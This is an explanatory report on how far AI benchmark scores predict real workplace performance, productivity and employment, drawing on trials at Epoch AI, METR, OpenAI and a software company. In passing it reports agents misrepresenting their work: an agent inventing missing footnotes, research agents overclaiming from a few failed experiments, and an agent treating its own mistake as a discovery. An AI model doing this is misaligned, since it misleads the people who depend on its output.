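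Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), argue that research requires far more than abstract reasoning and programming. They expect that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will be able to do most other jobs too. Broad automation would then come before or alongside automated research, and coding skill alone would not be enough to automate research. They also argue that people overestimate how much research contributes to economic growth compared with ordinary investment and labour. Their first point matters more here, because AI research could still speed up AI progress even if research in general contributes modestly to growth.

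Forecasts of this feedback depend heavily on how difficult each further improvement is. Suppose the time horizon takes four months to double. Ten more doublings take 40 months if the pace stays constant, 26 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 64 months if each takes 10% more. According to METR's note, changing a similar assumption about the difficulty of successive doublings in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

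## Agents given an organisation's own work

Benchmarks leave out most of the unwritten knowledge and awkward remaining tasks that stop an agent from replacing a worker. A few organisations have tested agents more directly by giving them work that their own staff do and having the results judged by the people who would have used them.

### Eleven tasks at Epoch

Epoch AI's trial in October 2026 used 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each of the six models got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the results by hand.

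The two leading models averaged 65% overall, but models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. For example, Hong and colleagues showed Fable 5.1 many of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one. The model put so much information into its graph that it was hard to read, while a staff designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart, so its main weakness here was probably deciding what to leave out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with well-defined tasks.

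No model's work fully met Epoch's standard on any of the tasks, but this is partly because of how Epoch chose them. It had removed the basic chart task, and with that task included, Fable 5.1 would have passed about one in 12. The sample is also small. Even if Epoch had picked the 11 tasks at random, 11 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 24%. Hong's November follow-up makes the result more convincing, because newer models also failed to meet the standard.

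Whether work that meets 65% of the requirements is useful depends on what is missing. A colleague can add a missing chart label in a minute. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, in which a badly chosen limit spoiled 22% of the runs, would need new runs and new conclusions, even if the mistake affected only a few rubric items. Hong and colleagues consider such outputs potentially helpful, but somebody has to find and fix each mistake, and a rubric score doesn't include the time this takes.

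Agents can meet most of a task's requirements far more often than they meet all of them. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks in simulated projects that contain thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones missed details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. The stronger models' work can therefore take longer to check, because a reviewer has to read the same sources to find what is missing.

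### An earlier attempt by one employee

Epoch's trial grew out of a smaller one that Anson Ho, a researcher there, ran in February. He chose three tasks that he expected to be difficult for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an agent to do it (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026).

The first task was to rebuild the web page where visitors can experiment with GATE, Epoch's economic model of automation. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the original's and some features were missing, so Ho considered it unusable. The second task was to write an article about a forecasting survey using the survey's data. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and gave explanations without evidence. Ho sent about 40 comments over two rounds. The model fixed some problems but created others,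 and Ho concluded that he would rather start from scratch.

The third task was to transfer a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. Ho needs about two hours for this and finds it boring. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying the text. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but left out some footnotes and made up the rest. At one point its cursor hovered over the publish button, and a click could have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

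AI did worst on the most routine of the three tasks, and Ho concluded that it was okay at writing articles but could not build a complex interactive page by itself. He still expected it to master the page first, with an even chance of success by about the end of 2027, compared with mid-2028 for the transfer and late 2028 or early 2029 for the article. Ho himself finds writing an article easier than building the page. His forecasts are one person's guesses, but they fit the evidence that how hard a task is for people does not reliably predict how hard it is for AI when comparing different kinds of work.

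Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three. Staff at Epoch used to prepare for podcasts mainly by writing questions in advance. If a model wrote better questions, they would concentrate on understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-ups. Models in the October trial got no feedback, which is harsher than the conditions a new employee works under, but when Ho tried the article, 40 comments weren't enough to fix Opus 4.5's draft.

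### Two unpublished research questions

A research paper is a much larger piece of work than any of Ho's tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not find the answers online or remember them from training. An author who had spent months on the same question graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

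Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented graphics processors and full access to the web. The agents did all of the engineering, searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, most of whom expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers had to fix only one technical fault themselves, a bug in the scaffold.

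Both authors rejected the results, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One question was how to detect distribution shift, which happens when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. The agent discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model couldn't help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, said it was "a huge leap" to make this general claim from a few failed signals.

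An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had made nearly the same objection. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, these internal reviewers never recommended accepting either paper, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. They could have started fresh copies of themselves that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but rarely did. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

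Both authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. In the other project, about the personas that language models adopt, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents lacked the judgment to see that a small experiment could not support their conclusion, and the ability to find another approach when one failed. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

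Two rejections are weak evidence by themselves. The surveyed collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. If that had been correct for each paper, both would have been rejected about half the time. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

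The agents' logs are better evidence than the scores because the same faults appeared with a different model and scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex software, made a new attempt at the distribution-shift question. It found a real dataset to work with, whereas Opus 4.8 had mostly used artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, largely trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. In an earlier experiment by the same group, an agent had built and released an iPhone app by itself. The contrast suggests that the agents had real engineering skill but that finishing a research project takes more than that skill.

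### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies can observe far more research work than outsiders can, but they decide what to measure and publish. All their figures here are self-reported. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made one piece of training code run about 52 times as fast. In September, it said it had seen no sustained doubling of its overall pace of development.

The two statements are easy to reconcile. An agent can measure precisely how fast code runs after every change, and even a 52-fold speed-up of half the work would not quite double the overall pace, because the other half would take as long as before. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies the same bottleneck arithmetic to research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates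 each one. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, but the list at least makes it harder to mistake progress on one task for progress on the whole programme.

OpenAI publishes agents' success rates on assignments from its own researchers. In September it said that more than half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports later figures for the share of assignments that agents completed alone. The table also gives horizons from fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths.

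| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two- to four-hour assignments completed without intervention | 23% | 46% |
| Four- to eight-hour assignments completed without intervention | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

These horizons are rough, since each curve is based on two points and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, but they help explain a disagreement about the trend. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and the table also shows little growth at 80%. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to the recent pace on benchmarks. It is still much shorter than on benchmarks, where METR already put the best model at 16 hours or more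 in May.

Changes in what researchers delegate could distort either trend. Researchers may give agents harder assignments as they come to trust them more, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn to avoid assignments that agents fail, which would exaggerate it.

At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical tasks without help, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure and 25% of those that involved software for running trained models for users. High coding scores therefore don't make software the easiest work to delegate. The difference doesn't prove that the models write better than they program, because an internal message may have to meet a lower standard than software that many people depend on.

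These results also depend on unusually heavy spending. OpenAI estimates that the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. An ordinary company might get worse results from the same models on a smaller budget. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that need a lot of correction, and OpenAI's measures of research activity don't show that science is advancing faster.

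### Half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun is strong evidence that agents can do large pieces of real work. People use Bun to run JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Anthropic acquired it in 2025. Agents reportedly translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. A small team would normally need many months to rewrite that much code.

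If the new version was about as long as the old one, the agents produced nearly 49,000 lines a day. To read all of it, an engineer reading for eight hours a day would have had to read about 100 lines a minute, so human review cannot have been the main safeguard. The project must have relied heavily on automatic checks.

A port is unusually well suited to such checks. The old program is an exact specification, since the new version should do the same thing for any input. Existing tests can reveal where the two differ, and Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, rejects many common errors before any test starts. An agent can then correct its code and try again without asking anyone what the user wants. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment could repeat their work just as often, but they had no test that could show whether a different question or a better dataset would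 have made a good paper.

Nobody has repeated the port without the tests, so we can't say how much they contributed, but the MirrorCode benchmark gives some indication. According to Mantell and Stewart, models in the benchmark rebuild 25 real programs without the source code or human help. Since models can rebuild large programs this way, having the old code to translate may not be essential. An exact target may matter more, because in MirrorCode the original program still defines the right behaviour.

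*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes the general case that agents can handle enormous software projects if the results are easy to check. It tentatively put the 50% horizon for such tasks, as of 1 March, between a month and several years. A counter-argument in the same discussion is that enough people, each working only briefly, could also complete many of these tasks. By that measure the horizon is much shorter, because nobody has to keep track of months of work. Much of a port can probably be divided this way, with separate agents translating separate files, although making the parts work together requires knowledge of the whole.

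The port is therefore some evidence that coding benchmarks measure economically relevant capability. SWE-bench and similar tests also supply existing code and automatic checks, and success under those conditions can produce valuable software. The port provides much less evidence about the decision to rewrite Bun in Rust, or about how easy people will find the new code to maintain. Other organisations could create similar conditions by writing thorough tests before they bring in agents. For new products, though, they would first have to decide exactly what the software should do, which is often a large part of the work.

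### Who chooses the work

These trials are more realistic than most benchmarks because the work and the standards are real. They can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, such as an agent treating its own mistake as a discovery. We can't use them to estimate what share of an organisation's work AI could do, because the hosts chose the tasks for other reasons. Ho wanted hard tasks, Kirgis and colleagues wanted open-ended ones, and a software company has good reason to start with a project that its tests can check.

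The organisations in these tests are also unusual. Epoch's staff study AI and OpenAI's researchers help build it, so they probably get more out of agents than most employers would. Journalists have run similar experiments, but these have the same problem. Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* describes an agent that took assignments from an editor and wrote the section usually written by a writer at the technology newsletter. The experiment "went pretty well", but the writer kept the job, and six months later had Claude Fable 5 try the editor's work. A court clerk or a nursing manager might get very different results.

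Ho suggests that people in other occupations pick three tasks that take up much of their time, let AI attempt them and record where it fails. This would broaden the evidence, though people might still pick tasks that make a good story. An organisation could avoid this bias by recording every assignment for a month, drawing some at random and having colleagues grade the results without knowing who did the work. The organisation would need nearly 100 assignments to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points, about nine times as many as Epoch used.

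## Do productivity and employment follow the scores?

Most benchmarks measure what an AI system can do alone, but most people who use AI at work still do part of the job themselves. The relevant measure for them is uplift, or how much faster or better they work with AI than without it. A benchmark score alone doesn't determine uplift, because uplift also depends on how long people take to check and fix the AI's work.

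### Sixteen developers and a coin toss

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen programmers listed jobs they planned to do on their own open-source projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They estimated how long each job would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it. Because they defined the jobs before the toss, they couldn't later split the work into smaller pieces that would make AI look more productive.

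The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for five years on average. A typical task took about two hours. When the toss allowed AI, the programmers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Across 246 tasks, AI made the programmers' work take 19% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

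The slowdown is odd because the programmers were free to ignore the AI, and if they had known when it would help, access to it could hardly have made them much slower. Becker and colleagues therefore count too much optimism about the AI among five likely causes. The other four are that the programmers knew their code too well to need much help, the projects were large and old, the AI lacked information that people on the project knew but had not written down, and it was unreliable enough that the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Screen recordings show them spending less of their time writing code or looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Some said the work took less effort with AI, so they may have willingly given up some speed.

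Becker and colleagues see the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in real use than benchmarks suggest. But METR's own benchmark gave little reason to expect a large time saving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, based on how long tasks take people new to the code. In METR's small comparison, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so a two-hour job for these programmers would be a task of 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. With a slope of 0.6, the model would complete only 4% to 12% of such jobs by itself. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from just four tasks, but comparing the one-hour horizon directly with the two-hour jobs would have been far too optimistic.

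Programmers using AI had done much better in two laboratory experiments, finishing 21% and 56% faster. The 56% speedup came on a task similar to a benchmark item, writing a very basic web server that had to pass a set of tests the programmers could see. The difference in results is consistent with the evidence on messy software work, although the two kinds of study also differed in how well participants knew the code.

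### Nobody wants to be in the control group

These results are out of date, since the tools date from early 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. This time AI appeared to speed developers up, but the estimates are imprecise.

| | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
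|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low, because AI's popularity skewed which developers and tasks were included. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from joining.

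Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has nine jobs that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI would save 18 of the 38 hours. If the developer withholds the 20-hour job, the trial will find no saving. One participant described avoiding this kind of task because doing it by hand would be too painful.

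The measured times had also changed in meaning. Some developers did something unrelated while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests and amount of documentation they wrote, differed with and without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way.

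METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but describes its data as only very weak evidence of how much. The refusals show that developers value the tools, but not how much time the tools save. The programmers in the first trial also liked AI, yet they misjudged its effect by nearly 40 percentage points.

Every alternative that METR is considering has a drawback. It could assign fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding the ones where AI helps most, but the tasks would no longer come from their own work. It could instead have each developer use AI for every task or for none. People who depend on AI would then have even more reason not to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

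*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that less experienced workers gained most from AI in studies of writing and customer support, which used older models. It also reports that performance dropped when workers used AI on tasks beyond what the model could do well. The first finding fits METR's early trial, in which AI offered little to people who knew their code thoroughly, but it doesn't seem to hold across programming in general. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised the output of junior and senior engineers by statistically similar amounts.

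### A company that set out to double its output

That company sells customer-support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits. Its records, which He and colleagues obtained, cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

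The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company could account for part of that increase, so He et al. used a difference-in-differences design. They compared the change in developers' output after they began using AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. If output rises by 50% in the first group and 20% in the second, the estimated effect of AI is a 25% increase (1.5/1.2 = 1.25).

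By this method, AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the developers had reached in April 2026. Only about 12% came as soon as a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use. The method assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have followed a path similar to their colleagues'. Flat output before adoption supports this assumption, but developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither result is clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute gains from AI to the passage of time. Overall, the evidence that AI increased output is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of increase.

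There is little sign that developers gamed the announced target, for example by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Most of the extra code was merged, although the share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%. Applying these shares to the monthly figures gives about 1.95 times as many merged pull requests per developer, and more than three times as many that were never merged. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, which suggests that sudden failures did not become more common, but this measure doesn't capture slow damage such as code becoming hard to maintain. Bug fixes rose faster than new features, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults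 or ones that AI had introduced.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and human review did not keep up. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. METR's maintainers, by comparison, rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed automatic tests. If this company's reviewers had applied the same standard to every change, they would probably have merged fewer changes or taken longer to review them.

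Even under these favourable conditions, the gains depended heavily on the code. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the estimated gain in older ones was only 12%, which could be due to chance. The older repositories also used older technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, the result resembles that of METR's first trial, where the projects were ten years old on average.

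### From written code to used software

Customers benefit from a pull request only once the company releases the software and they use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through each stage from lines of code to releases. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might be using AI secretly.

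The study covered three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete an assigned task alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and one pull request may contain several commits. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
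|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The widely quoted gain of 180% is the sum of three separate gains in commits. No single group of developers achieved it, because the autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted that tool in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. It is also based on averages of individual percentage gains, which give occasional programmers as much weight as busy ones. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their total commits rise by only 11%. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three gains add up to 90%.

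People may adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits also jumped after people adopted these products, but the effect soon faded, leaving no lasting increase for one product and a 23% increase for the other. Timing may therefore explain some of the measured AI effect, but probably not most of it.

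To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of output from the stage before and human work:

G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

A is the factor by which output grew at the earlier stage, and G is the resulting growth factor at the next stage if people put in no more work. θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and ρ describes how well that output can replace human effort, with a strongly negative ρ meaning that it is a poor replacement. The values θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3 best fit the autocomplete results.

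Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, from which the formula predicts 54% more files, close to the measured 51%. Repeating the calculation for each later stage gives 9% more releases, against a measured 10%. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would increase output at the next stage by only 59%, because people would still have to organise and check it. The formula underestimates what agents achieve, which makes sense because they also help with the later stages.

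The fit is good, but it uses two adjustable constants to match five results, so it doesn't prove that human bottlenecks are the cause. The units also change from one stage to the next. AI tends to write long-winded code, so the number of lines exaggerates the gain at the start. A release may contain more improvements than it used to, so counting releases may understate the gain at the end. Both effects would make the loss between code and product look larger than it is.

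The effect on releases is also the least certain result. Most developers publish no releases in a typical period, so the analysis covers only a minority of developers. The increase was 29% for those who adopted Claude Code, but practically zero for those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome but little at SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase on any of the four platforms, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users.

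These apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Demand is also limited, because customers don't gain more time to use apps when programmers write more good ones. Flat downloads are therefore weak evidence about how well AI writes code, but better evidence against assuming that extra code translates directly into economic value. The stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which is what the engineers in He and colleagues' study worked on.

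Earlier estimates were much smaller. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that developers who moved to using AI for 30% of their code made 2.4% more commits per quarter. It put the value of AI-assisted coding in the United States at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year, or $64 billion to $96 billion if the gains were as large as those in randomised trials. The value changes nearly sevenfold depending on the productivity estimate used, so such figures can't be more reliable than the trials behind them.

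### Do better models produce larger gains?

If benchmarks measure something useful for work, people should gain more when they get a model with a higher score. Demirer and colleagues have some evidence of this. They followed only developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, so that later adopters couldn't affect the trend. The gain was fairly stable while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The gain did not grow among early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change in 2022.

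He and colleagues looked for similar jumps at their company but could not isolate any, because each new model arrived while developers were rapidly increasing their use of AI. As a check, they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it seemed to have as large an effect as the real releases. Growing experience fits their results better than it fits Demirer and colleagues', but neither study can fully separate the effect of experience from that of better models. The results for the early Claude Code users also end in December, only a few weeks after the release of Opus 4.5.

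Neither study tested whether larger benchmark gains predict larger productivity gains. A new model may also be faster or come with better software, so even a clear jump in productivity after its release would not show that the improvement measured by the benchmark caused it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment is less directly tied to benchmark scores than productivity is, because employers can respond to higher productivity by cutting jobs or by taking on more work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Since November 2022, employment had grown by 6% overall and by 4% in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations.

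Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Just over half of that gap comes from the decline in exposed jobs, and the rest from growth in the other occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap.

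Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The decline in young people's employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing some junior staff. The pattern persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

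They do not claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for an occupation's education level, although that might be because AI is good at what people learn from formal education. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, but by November 2022 their relative position was roughly back to its pre-pandemic level, so the later decline isn't just a return to normal.

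The Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work has reduced junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he says that this hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The article also describes a New York Fed analysis that found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young workers. New employees may be harder to train when their colleagues are at home.

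Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains after they control for remote work. The two analyses also measure different things. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers young people's employment in exposed occupations without being unemployed. Still, AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, so the explanations are hard to separate. Exposed jobs that require being in an office would provide a better test, because young people should be losing ground there too if AI is the main cause.

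Other evidence suggests that much of the weak job market for young workers has a cause other than AI. EPI's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although graduates are far more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* notes that graduates' prospects had been worsening for years before companies used much AI. Only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey of September 2023. Both points are evidence against AI as the main cause of youth unemployment in general, but AI could still have a smaller effect in particular occupations.

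The timing of these figures makes them hard to connect with benchmarks. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and UK from 2022. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes, and models of that period seem unlikely to have replaced many junior employees. Employers might have hired fewer people because they expected better models, but then employment would be following expectations rather than capability. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the gap widened from 15% to 19%, while the longest measured time horizon went from about two hours to at least 16. The two needn't grow in proportion, but employment clearly doesn't track the horizon closely.

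These studies also don't use benchmark scores to decide which jobs are exposed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes how they combine employment records with measures of exposure or use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely mainly on GPT-4's ratings of which O*NET tasks a language model could help with, and on records of what people ask Claude to do. If employment fell in occupations rated as highly exposed, that could support the ratings, but it wouldn't show whether SWE-bench or GDPval is a good test.

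### Adoption, profit and revenue

The share of firms that use AI is a crude measure of adoption, because a firm counts the same whether one employee tries a chatbot or every engineer runs agents all day. He et al. found that starting to use AI was worth about 12%, and that most of the gain came later with heavier use. A survey that records only whether a firm uses AI would miss most of this difference.

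Profits are also hard to interpret because they depend on what competitors do. A software company that cuts its costs with AI should see its profits rise, but if its competitors do the same, they may all have to lower their prices, and customers will get most of the benefit. Firms also pay for licences and training before they see much in return. A company that reports no effect on profit may therefore have gained nothing from AI, or it may have saved a good deal and passed the savings on to customers.

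AI companies' revenue is better evidence that their products are useful, since businesses don't usually keep paying for tools that don't help them. At the company in He and colleagues' study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold in nine months, from $42 to $856 per developer. Output per developer rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level over the same period, so the AI cost of each pull request grew more than tenfold, to about $19. That was probably still small compared with the cost of the engineer's time.

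The company's number of developers rose along with its spending on AI. Total output grew 3.1-fold and output per developer 2.09-fold, which implies about 50% more developers than in early 2025. Some of them may have been managers who had gone back to writing code, but the company was clearly not using AI to replace programmers. An AI provider would have recorded rapidly growing revenue from this customer, which a forecaster could easily have mistaken for money spent on replacing workers.

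Revenue can overstate usefulness for a while. According to He and colleagues, Coinbase dismissed engineers who refused to adopt AI tools. When people have to use a tool, their usage costs money whether or not it helps them. The programmers in METR's first trial would probably have been willing to pay for tools that were slowing them down.

### Slow adoption, weak capability or late statistics

At least three explanations could account for high benchmark scores alongside modest changes in the economy. Firms may be slow to adopt capable systems, the systems may be less capable at real work than their scores suggest, or the benefits may exist but not yet appear in the statistics. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. Computers did eventually raise productivity, after companies had reorganised their work and trained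 their staff. That history makes slow adoption plausible for AI as well, but a technology that never raised productivity would also show little effect in its early years.

National figures can't separate these three explanations because all of them predict similar numbers, but more detailed records can. If adoption is the problem, people who keep using the same model should become more productive as they learn and as their employer changes its procedures, whereas if capability is the problem, their gains should level off until a better model is available. Autocomplete in 2022 fits the second pattern, but it was a simple tool with little to learn. For agents, some evidence fits each pattern.

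The company that He and colleagues studied already used AI heavily, and its old and new code had the same budget, managers and target, but the clear gains were in the new code. General reluctance to adopt AI can't explain that difference. Either the tools were worse at old code, or developers used them less on it, perhaps because they had found that the tools didn't work well there.

Late statistics are the easiest of the three to rule out. Monthly app-store records are available without a government survey, and they showed no increase in use. For business software, a company could check how soon customers get the features they ask for and how often the software fails. If these don't improve over several years of heavy AI use, the official figures can't be the source of the delay.

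Some of the remedies don't require better models. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises firms to form smaller teams and move people to the later stages of development, where work piles up. If firms that did this released much more software with the same models, capability would not have been the main constraint. If they released no more than before, we could no longer blame how they had organised the work.

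This would test a particular benchmark only if researchers also recorded its scores. They could take several kinds of task from one workplace and measure how often the AI completes each kind alone, as a benchmark does. They would then randomly assign similar tasks to people with and without AI, and check whether people save the most time on the kinds with the highest scores. Because the researchers would choose the tasks, participants couldn't withhold the ones they most want AI for. If a new model doubled the success rate on one kind of task but people saved no more time on it, the benchmark would be a poor guide to uplift on that kind of task. Slow adoption couldn't explain the result, because everyone in the AI group would already be using the model.
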